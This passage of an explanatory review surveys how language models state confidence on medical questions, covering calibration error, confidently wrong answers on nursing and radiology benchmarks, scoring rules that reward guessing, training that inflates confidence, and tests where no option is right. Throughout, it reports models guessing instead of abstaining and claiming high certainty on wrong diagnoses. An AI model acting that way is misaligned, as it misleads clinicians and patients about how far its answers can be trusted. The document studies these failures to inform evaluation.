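| 95% | 850 | 150 | 150 |
| 80% | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| 70% | 600 | 400 | 0 |

The model that gives 80% confidence is underconfident, which ECE counts the same as overconfidence. The model that gives 70% is overconfident and very often wrong, but a doctor who saw "70%" would have some warning.

There is a sound idea behind the remark. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Rearranging this gives

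error rate = ECE + (1 − average confidence)

The second term cannot be negative, so such a model with an ECE of 0.10 gets at least one answer in ten wrong. The ECE alone does not show how confident the model was in those wrong answers.

Gemini 2.5 comes close to the case that Boie and colleagues describe. It got 9.6% of its answers wrong, with an ECE of 0.094. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was 99.8%, and it was almost completely confident in nearly all its mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more mistakes but had a lower ECE because it reported lower confidence, averaging at most 94.6%.

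*Performance of the Large Language Models* directly counts confident errors on 237 questions from China's licensing exam for nurses, treating a confidence score of 8 or more as high. GPT-4o got 71 questions wrong and gave high confidence on 67 of them (28% of all questions). Gemini 2.0 Pro was confidently wrong on 30 questions (13%) and DeepSeek V3 on 33 (14%). GPT-4o gave low confidence on only five answers, so a reviewer who rechecked just those would have caught four of its 71 errors.

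### Radiologists and models on the same scale

A test can also include confidence in its scoring. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India did this in the second version of its radiology benchmark, RadLE ("Radiology's Last Exam"). The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the results for 16 models on 200 imaging cases. For each case, the model either gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

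The maximum score was 2,000 points, or ten per case. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The radiologists' score is equivalent to giving about 99 more right answers than wrong ones, all with full confidence, and Claude Fable 5's is equivalent to about 76 more. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, nearly equal to the radiologists', but scored fewer points than Claude Fable 5. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing doubtful cases to a human.

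Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained for medicine did much worse. They attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The CRASH Lab believes several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

RadLE's cases are unusually hard, so the scores are little evidence of how models perform on routine scans. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), by the benchmark's developers, describes the 50 cases of the first version as complex and difficult even for radiologists. On that version, which scored only accuracy, radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, GPT-5 30%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro between 51% and 57% depending on how the testers ran it. When The Decoder reported on the second version, the developers had announced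 a full paper but not yet published it, and the article gives no margins of error for the scores. A difference of 230 points is probably meaningful, but small differences between models may not be.

### Why guessing pays

Most medical tests have no such penalty. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it answers and zero if it declines, so answering is never worse, however small p is. For example, a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average.

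Guessing can raise a model's leaderboard score substantially. A model that can answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions, and can only guess at the rest, has an accuracy of 80% if it declines those 200. If it guesses, it gets about 50 of them right and its accuracy rises to 85%, but it also gives about 150 more wrong answers, which count the same as declined questions.

Now let each wrong answer cost k points. The expected score for answering becomes

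p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for declining, only when

p > k/(1 + k)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of a third of a point for a wrong answer, a blind guess among four options has an expected score of zero. A hospital could use the formula in reverse. If it considers a wrong diagnosis nine times as bad as a right one is good, the model should decline to answer whenever its chance of being right is below 90%.

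A penalty for wrong answers works only if the model's confidence is accurate enough to apply the threshold. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, the threshold for answering is 90% confidence. The model would answer all of those questions and lose an average of one point on each.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, attribute models' overconfidence partly to this incentive, drawing on a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. The incentive applies to training as well as to published scores. When reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer, every lucky guess reinforces guessing.

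RadLE's rule removes the reward for wild guesses, but it may not encourage accurate confidence. The Decoder does not give the points for the middle of the scale. If gains and losses match at every level, and a confidence of c puts c points at stake, the expected score is

c × p − c × (1 − p) = c(2p − 1)

When the chance of being right, p, is above 50%, the expected score rises with the claimed confidence, c, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would score best by claiming full confidence. The radiologists could have gained in the same way, so the rule does not favour the models. But a developer who trained a model to maximise this score would get one that declines to answer when its chance of being right is below 50% and claims certainty when it is above.

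### What training does to confidence

The incentive to guess explains why models rarely decline to answer, but not why they attach a figure like 95% to a guess. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating people, who tend to choose high, round numbers when they write down how sure they are. This pattern was clearest in the smaller models they tested.

Later stages of training can also damage good calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after the training that followed pretraining. This included preference training, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind they prefer more probable. After pretraining alone, the probability GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched its accuracy on a subset of general exam questions, but the match was much worse after the further training.

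A simple calculation shows how rewards can do this. Imagine a large group of patients whose descriptions are identical. 60% of them have had a heart attack, 30% have an aortic dissection and 10% have a pulmonary embolism. A perfectly calibrated model gives the three diagnoses those same probabilities. If it samples its answer accordingly and earns one point for each correct diagnosis, its average reward is

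0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

If the model always answers "heart attack", its average reward is 0.60. Training that maximises the reward therefore pushes the probability of "heart attack" towards 100%, even though that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model becomes more accurate, but its token probability is no longer a useful measure of confidence. Preference training can have the same effect if people usually choose the likelier diagnosis. If they also prefer firm answers to hedged ones, the training will make the model's wording more confident too.

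This calculation concerns token probabilities, and the effect on stated confidence is less clear. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how well models judge their own answers, lists the influence of later training as an unsettled question. Boie and colleagues suspect that companies' different training methods explain some of the differences in their table, but they did not test this.

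Developers can also train for accurate confidence directly, with a reward that is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. The logarithmic scoring rule has this property. If the model states confidence q, its reward is log q when the answer is right and log(1 − q) when it is wrong. The expected reward is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = p. With a 60% chance of being right and natural logarithms, a model that states 60% has an expected reward of −0.67, and one that states 95% has −1.23. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* applies the rule to models that write radiology reports, with a confidence figure either for the whole report or for each sentence. The method, called ConRad, substantially improved calibration, and its figures for whole reports agreed well with clinicians' judgment.

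Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics that were not in the training set. The correlation with this probability was 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training and 0.73 for the trained prediction. Part of the improvement may come from the change of method, because the trained prediction is computed from the model's internal values, while the stated confidence is text that the model writes.

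On medical questions, the trained models had largely learned to predict their consistency rather than their accuracy. Yax and colleagues measured consistency, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. For Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA, the trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

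A model that keeps choosing the same option is often right, but it can also keep choosing the same wrong one. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a 95% probability and divides the remaining 5% equally among the other three. Its chance of answering correctly is under 2%, but its consistency is 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence was far too high on many MedMCQA questions of this kind. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions.

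The ability to predict consistency appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, whereas the ability to predict accuracy came later and worked only on questions close to the training data. Training like this might therefore give a hospital much of the benefit of sampling without repeated runs, but like sampling, it would miss errors the model makes every time. Yax and colleagues tested models with at most about 14 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning first, so larger models that do reason first may behave differently.

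### How often current models guess

The best recent figures on guessing come from a general knowledge test, not a medical one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis puts 3,000 open-answer questions to each model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and a model can decline any of them. Health is one of six subject areas, alongside fields such as law and software engineering, and the figures here cover all six together. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

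rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. In the results accompanying Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%.

Suppose two models with these two rates each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first would also give about 24 wrong answers, and the second fewer than two. A user would then find that 28% of the first model's answers were wrong, compared with about 3% of the second's.

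The hallucination rate can mislead if it is read alone. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is around 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, but that rate covers only the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, 8%. A model can achieve that by declining to answer nearly every question it does not know, even if it knows very little.

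The rate can change greatly from one model to the next. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The 51% is not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% because the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that when the test first appeared, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

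Newer models do not always guess less. According to The Decoder, Meta nearly halved its model's hallucination rate with Muse Spark 1.1, which declines to answer more often than its predecessor. xAI's Grok 4.5 has a higher hallucination rate than the model it replaced, although it answers more questions correctly.

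## Overconfidence when information is missing or no option is right

A perfectly calibrated model can still answer when it should ask for missing information. Suppose a note about a man with chest pain leaves out his blood pressure. Of every 100 patients who fit the note, 60 have had a heart attack, 30 have an aortic dissection and 10 have a pulmonary embolism. A model that answers "heart attack" with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong about 40 patients. Some of those errors are avoidable, because a nurse can measure blood pressure in both arms within minutes.

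Suppose the measurement finds a large difference between the arms in 12 of the 30 dissections, 3 of the 60 heart attacks and none of the embolisms (the figures are invented). A model that requests the measurement can diagnose a dissection in the 15 patients with a difference and a heart attack in the other 85. It is correct for 12 + 57 = 69 patients, compared with 60 without the measurement. Its confidence can match its accuracy both before and after it gets the result, so its ECE does not show that it should have requested the measurement.

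Sometimes the model should wait, because no diagnosis is justified until a test result arrives or the symptoms develop. If a doctor asks which of four drugs to give and all four are unsuitable, the model should reject them all. Standard exam questions don't require either response, since they supply the necessary facts and always include a right option. To test these behaviors, researchers alter exam questions or write new ones.

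### Removing the right option

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a test that adds confidence scores to multiple-choice medical questions. It includes questions whose correct option is missing and questions that nobody could answer. All twelve models tested had trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge and gave confident answers even when no option was correct.

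The reanalysis *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (May 2026) tested two OpenAI models on 1,373 MetaMedQA items. For each item, the models had to give an answer, a confidence score and a judgment on whether more information was needed.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
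| Missing right options recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable items recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did well by the usual measures, with an AUROC far above the 0.70 that GPT-4o's stated confidence reached on US licensing questions in 2024. But it failed to detect about a third of the cases where the right option was missing and 44% of the unanswerable items. GPT-4.1-nano is a small model, so the gap between the columns reflects size as well as progress.

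A model can have a low ECE despite failures like these because ECE is an average over all the questions. For example, a model might give 92% confidence on every question in a test with 900 ordinary questions and 100 unanswerable ones. If it handles 92% of the ordinary questions correctly but only half of the unanswerable ones, its overall accuracy is 87.8% and its ECE is 0.042. On the unanswerable questions alone, its confidence is 42 percentage points too high.

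In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. They put both versions of each question to six models in March and April 2025. On the altered questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three models each lost between 18 and 25 right answers.

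The altered question is harder, so the drop is weaker evidence of pattern matching than Bedi and colleagues suggest. They argue that a model that reasoned through the medicine would score the same on both forms. But a model can pick the right option from a list just by ranking it above the others, while choosing "none" requires ruling out every other option. A model that rules out each of three wrong options 80% of the time, independently, will rule out all three only 51% of the time. Still, the two reasoning models lost far fewer answers than Llama did, so the extra difficulty does not affect all models equally.

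In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale, with 17 models and three sets of questions. The hardest set came from JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of real cases that ask what the doctor should do next. When "None of the above" replaced the right option, leaving three wrong ones, GPT-5.2 chose it about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. Several open models, including all four versions of Gemma 3, chose it less often than the 25% expected from random guessing.

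Only 68 of the 100 altered questions in the smaller study passed the clinician's check, which is a reason to treat these rates with care. When the best treatment is removed from the options, the second-best may become a reasonable choice, particularly if the question is what to do next. Guo and colleagues did not examine how close their wrong options were to the right one, so some answers they counted as wrong may have been defensible. Neither study tested doctors on the altered questions for comparison.

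Guo and colleagues define a model's "humility deficit" as the gap between its accuracy on normal questions and its success at rejecting all the options when none is right. They found that the deficit tends to grow with model size. Part of that growth comes from how the deficit is calculated. A small model that guesses at random among four options scores 25% on both tasks and has no deficit, while a larger model that scores 90% and 50% has a deficit of 40 points, although it is better at both. The rate at which a model rejects bad options is more useful to a hospital than the gap.

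### Options that admit doubt

The wording of the option also matters. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" in about 50% of questions, "I don't know" in 25% and "I need assistance" in 20%, although each was the only acceptable choice when it appeared. Guo and colleagues suspect that models avoid options that give them less authority, and attribute this to training that rewards helpfulness. A simpler possible explanation is that a model that can identify all the treatments offered as wrong may also be able to identify the right one, which would make "I don't know" false.

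That explanation does not cover what happened when the models were told to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every option and "I don't know" if they were unsure. Averaged over the 17 models, 71% of the answers on the JAMA cases were wrong options and only 5% were "I don't know". GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, which is too rarely for a model that picked a wrong treatment in half of its answers.

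Guo and colleagues also report that adding "I don't know" to the answer options can increase wrong answers, though the effect is inconsistent. Without a reasoning trace, GPT-5.2's share of wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. With a trace, it fell by 6 points on the JAMA cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. GPT-5.2 answered 400 questions from each set, so chance could account for the smaller shifts, but adding the option clearly did not make the model cautious.

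Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, measured confidence as well as choices. They took 500 questions from MedMCQA and replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The results for four of their five models were as follows (the published rates for the fifth, LLaMA-3, do not add up):

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
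|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | over 99% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 69% | 19% |

GPT-5 has the worst result in the first column of figures and the best in the last. A test that counted only abstentions would rank it last. When the right option was present, GPT-5's confidence averaged 81% and its accuracy 83%. When that option was removed, it usually still picked one of the remaining answers, but its average confidence fell by 12 percentage points, compared with 5 for GPT-4o. If a hospital sent every answer with 80% confidence or less to a doctor, the doctor would see about three-quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers, about a third of GPT-4o's and almost none of Mistral's.

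Tahermazandarani and colleagues describe their study as a test of missing clinical information, but it is a weak one because they removed the correct answer rather than a fact about the patient. A doctor would probably object that the right drug was not on the list, and might well refuse to call the information insufficient. Deleting a figure that the answer depends on is a more direct test, and models can overlook the deletion there too.

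### Responding to new evidence

In practice, doctors learn facts one at a time and have to judge how much each should change the diagnosis. Medical schools assess this skill with script concordance tests. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain how to construct them. Each question gives a short case that even experts find uncertain, a diagnosis or treatment under consideration, and a new finding. The test-taker marks the effect of the finding on a scale from −2 to +2. For example, a doctor considering a diagnosis of heart attack learns that the patient's electrocardiogram is normal, which makes a heart attack less likely but does not rule it out.

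The test has no single right answer. A panel of experienced doctors, usually 10 to 20 of them, takes it first, and their answers determine the marks:

credit = panel members who chose this answer / panel members who chose the most popular answer

Suppose 15 doctors answer the question about the electrocardiogram:

| Effect on the diagnosis | Doctors | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (very unlikely) | 5 | 0.56 |
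| −1 (unlikely) | 9 | 1 |
| 0 (no effect) | 1 | 0.11 |
| +1 (more likely) | 0 | 0 |
| +2 (very likely) | 0 | 0 |

The final score is the average credit as a percentage. The panel members would average 79% on this question, because six of them disagreed with the majority. A score of 68% therefore does not mean 32% of the answers were wrong.

McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten models in a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Lower scores included 58.2% for o1-preview, 55.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 52.1% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 fully trained physicians. The reasoning models matched or beat the students on several exams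 but did not reach the level of senior residents or fully trained physicians.

Models trained to reason chose the ends of the scale too often, and they often failed to recognise when a finding should not change their judgement. In the example above, a model that answers −2 treats a normal electrocardiogram as nearly ruling out a heart attack. Fournier and colleagues note that human novices also find it hard to say that a piece of data has no significance, because that takes experience.

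PcMED Project suggests that training models to explain their thinking step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. The scores give this mixed support. GPT-4o, which has no such training, beat o1-preview both here and in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study with four models. But o3, which scored highest, is also a reasoning model. The scoring also rewards agreement with the panel, so a model that was right when most of the panel was wrong would lose marks.

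mARC-QA tests a related weakness, the habit of following a familiar pattern after a detail has made it inapplicable. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, researchers wrote 100 questions that each contain a strong cue and a reason to disregard it. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which normally raises the suspicion of bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information.

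DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50%, and o1 scored 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. In one error, o1 recommended taking a patient's blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. The questions are deliberately strange, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail with ordinary patients. Most of the physicians also got the same 20 questions wrong. On those 20, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 date from 2024 or earlier, and newer reasoning models may do better.

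### The first diagnosis and the last

At the start of a case, a doctor normally draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They gave 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, to 21 models in stages, from the first symptoms through testing to the final diagnosis and treatment. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Each model worked through every case three times.

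Technology Networks reports that all the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had the full information. But their failure rates for differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open.

Much of that contrast comes from the scoring. A list counted as a failure unless it included every correct condition and no incorrect one. If a model judges each of ten conditions correctly 85% of the time, independently, it fails on about 80% of lists. A final diagnosis usually involves far fewer judgments. When Rao and colleagues ran a regression on accuracy for each question, the gap between the two kinds of question was about 21 percentage points, which is a real weakness but far smaller than the failure rates imply.

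Results look very different under a more generous scoring rule. In a 2026 study in the journal Science, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, OpenAI's o1 wrote differential diagnoses for 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. The same study found that o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks. The two results are compatible because a list can contain the right disease and still omit another that the doctor ought to rule out.

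Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings switched off, so their figures probably understate what the newest of these models can do. They also did not include doctors or measure confidence. They inferred that models settle too early from incomplete or incorrect lists, but gaps in knowledge could equally produce such lists.

*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* tested models on 104 complex cases in three stages. With only the history and physical examination, the best model named the correct main diagnosis in 42% of cases. The best accuracy rose to 56% with basic laboratory results and scans. Low accuracy at an early stage is not a fault in itself, because any doctor would also improve with more information. A model would be overconfident if its confidence were as high at the first stage as at the last.

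### Confidence that follows the evidence

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) found that confidence does fall when facts are missing. Nazzal wrote 45 artificial cases of older patients with memory problems, and the model had to decide between an Alzheimer-type disorder and cognitive impairment caused by depression. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one side and whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal worded each case three ways, which made 135 trials. In 27 of these, the evidence was too balanced to support either answer.

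GPT-4.1-nano was right in about 94% of the other 108 trials, with an average confidence of 78%. Its confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about 5 points when information was missing. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.88), so a model's stated confidence can be informative.

Conflicting evidence, however, had almost no effect on confidence, and most of the errors came from one kind of conflicting case. When moderate signs of Alzheimer's disease appeared alongside signs of depression, the model tended to diagnose depression. It was right in 44% of these trials, with an average confidence of 73%. When moderate signs of depression appeared alongside some signs of Alzheimer's disease, it was right every time.

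The 44% is four right answers out of nine, from three cases, each worded three ways, so one more case could change it substantially. The pilot covers one pair of diagnoses, and the "right" answer in each case comes from weights Nazzal gave the symptoms, not from a patient's confirmed diagnosis. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so the study could not measure whether the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

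In the evenly balanced cases, where nothing favoured either of the two possible answers, confidence should have been near 50%. GPT-4.1-nano's average confidence was between 64% and 71%. Yet when it had to state separately whether more information was needed, it answered yes in all 27 of these trials, which would have been more informative to a doctor than the percentage.

The MetaMedQA reanalysis also tested GPT-4.1-nano, whose AUROC was only 0.58. Because both tests used the same model, the gap comes from the tasks. Nazzal's cases require a choice between two familiar conditions, with evidence that varies along one scale, whereas MetaMedQA covers many subjects and includes questions with no right option. The reanalysis used a framework developed for a test that closely matches Nazzal's, so the two studies are probably not independent. Together they suggest that stated confidence can be useful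 in a narrow, well-tested task, but that a good result there does not generalize to medicine as a whole.

### Getting a model to ask

The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. Tahermazandarani and colleagues also ran their 500 questions with the right options in place and added notes of increasing strength. The mildest note was that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest was an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain. With the strongest note, GPT-4o answered 13% of the questions wrongly with high confidence, down from 18%. For GPT-4o-mini, the share fell from 25% to 16%, but accuracy also fell by about 2 points.

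Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the warnings made no meaningful difference, because average confidence barely changed (from 91% to 90% for GPT-4o). Some of the improvement may come from answers that fell just below the cut-off for high confidence. But the experiment is weak evidence either way, because the warnings were false. Nothing had been removed from the questions, so a well-calibrated model would have been right to ignore the warnings.

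Reasoning before answering helps a little. Across the 17 models Guo and colleagues tested, it raised the rate of choosing "None of the above" by an average of 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases, which most resemble clinical practice.

Further training has produced larger gains. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes ConfiDx, a fine-tuned model with 70 billion parameters that judges whether a patient's notes are sufficient for a diagnosis. In one case, the notes did not meet the criteria for primary biliary cholangitis, a liver disease, and could also have indicated autoimmune hepatitis. ConfiDx recognised this kind of uncertainty with an accuracy between 80% and 90%. Five commercial models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7, scored between 45% and 65%. ConfiDx had an advantage because its developers trained it for this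 task, but the results show that a model can learn to recognise diagnostic uncertainty.

Prompts can also change how often a model asks clarifying questions. BODHI, a prompting framework that encourages models to ask before they answer, raised one model's rate from under 8% to 97%. The model was therefore able to ask but rarely did so by default, perhaps because training tends to reward an answer over an admission of doubt.

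A rate of 97% is excellent if nearly every case lacks an important fact, and a nuisance if few do. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases lack a fact that could change the answer. Three invented models illustrate the difference:

| How the model behaves | Needed questions asked | Needed questions missed | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks in 8% of cases, whatever they contain | 16 | 184 | 64 |
| Asks in 97% of cases, whatever they contain | 194 | 6 | 776 |
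| Asks in 80% of incomplete cases and 10% of complete ones | 160 | 40 | 80 |

The model that asks in 97% of cases misses the fewest gaps, but four out of five of its questions are needless. Doctors who receive that many needless questions would probably start skipping questions, including the ones that matter. The third model misses more gaps but asks a needless question in only 80 cases. To tell these models apart, a tester needs to use both complete and incomplete cases and report how often each model asks in each type.

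Nazzal's results may show this drawback. GPT-4.1-nano correctly asked for more information in every trial where facts were missing or the evidence was evenly balanced. All 22 of its mistakes on this judgment came in trials with clear or conflicting evidence. Six were in the nine trials where the evidence clearly but moderately favoured depression. If those cases contained enough information for a decision, as their design implies, the model asked for more unnecessarily.

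The downside of asking a question also depends on how long the answer takes and what happens in the meantime. For the man with chest pain, asking for the blood pressure in both arms takes a minute or two and may change the diagnosis. Asking for a full family history before recommending anything could delay the scan he urgently needs. A useful reply would recommend the scan at once, advise against blood thinners until the result is back, and ask for the blood pressure while the scanner is being prepared.

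## Answers that change with the wording and layout of a question

A model with all the facts it needs can still change its answer when someone rewords the question or lists the options in a different order. If the question about the man with chest pain offers a CT scan of the aorta as option B, moving the scan to D should change only the letter the model gives. An accuracy score can hide such changes, so researchers use other measures.

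### Flip rate, consistency and position bias

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes after a medically irrelevant change to the prompt. Some researchers report how often the answer to a reworded version differs from the answer to the original. Others count a question as flipped if any of its reworded versions gets a different answer, which gives a higher figure. If each of five rewordings independently changes 10% of the answers, the first method gives a flip rate of 10% and the second gives 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

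Two models can change their answers equally often but lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano both changed their answers on about 19.5% of questions, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-nano lost 8. More of Qwen's changes were from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

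Consistency is the share of a question's versions that receive the most common answer. If a model answers A, B, B, B and A to five phrasings of it, its consistency is 3/5, or 0.6. This is the same calculation as agreement between repeated runs, except that the prompt also changes from run to run.

Position bias measures whether a model favours certain places in the list of options. For four options, it is

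position bias = ¼ × Σ |share of predictions − share of right answers|

Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be in each position, and a model chooses A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. Its position bias is

(0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15)/4 = 0.10

A model that always chose A would have a position bias of 0.375. A model that guessed at random would have a bias near zero even though its answers would keep changing, so a low position bias does not show that answers are stable.

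Some answers would change even if the prompt were not reworded. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, sent each prompt to eight models three times at a temperature of zero. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in 95% of cases, GPT-6.2 Sol in 80%, and MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, in 18%. Some of these differences may be only in how the model worded the diagnosis, but a measure of how often rewording changes MedGemma's answers would mean little without repeating the same prompt for comparison.

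### Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

A changed answer is a failure only if both versions of the question mean the same thing. One common check is a similarity score. A program turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are, and texts about the same subject tend to score high. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, give the example of "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain". The two share a subject and most of their words, so they can get a high score even though they have opposite meanings. A change from "mild" to "severe" can also go undetected for the same reason.

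Language models can make this mistake too when they rate similarity directly. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), Llama 3.1 rated pairs of reports that differed by a single negation as too similar. Automatically chosen synonyms can also be wrong. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a similarity-based method that replaced "auscultation", the act of listening to the heart or lungs, with "stethoscope".

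A stricter check is whether each version implies the other. "Severe chest pain" implies "chest pain" but not the reverse, so a rewording that drops "severe" fails. Alkaeed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each of 200 exam questions, then ran three programs trained to detect implication. They kept a version if at least two of the programs detected implication in both directions, which left 1,776 of the 2,000. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed these, and 1,761 remained. Only one clinician took part, so the study could not measure how often doctors would disagree about the remaining versions.

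*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applied a similar rule to yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A rewording counted only if it would have the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray. GPT-5-mini applied the rule, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on 91.6% of 500 sampled pairs.

One of the paper's examples, which treats "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" as the same question, shows why the judges might disagree. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, but a lung can also collapse because something blocks an airway, so the right answers can differ. When two judges disagree on about 8% of pairs, a flip rate of 8% or 10% may include some justified changes of answer.

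Free-text answers also need to be checked for synonyms, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) first looks up both names in a medical dictionary that groups synonyms. For names the dictionary lacks, the paper uses a similarity score with a strict cut-off.

### Rewordings that change the answer

In *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, Ceballos-Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) collected instructions that doctors had written for a range of clinical tasks and tested them on seven models. Every model's performance varied substantially with the phrasing, and models trained on clinical text were especially sensitive to it.

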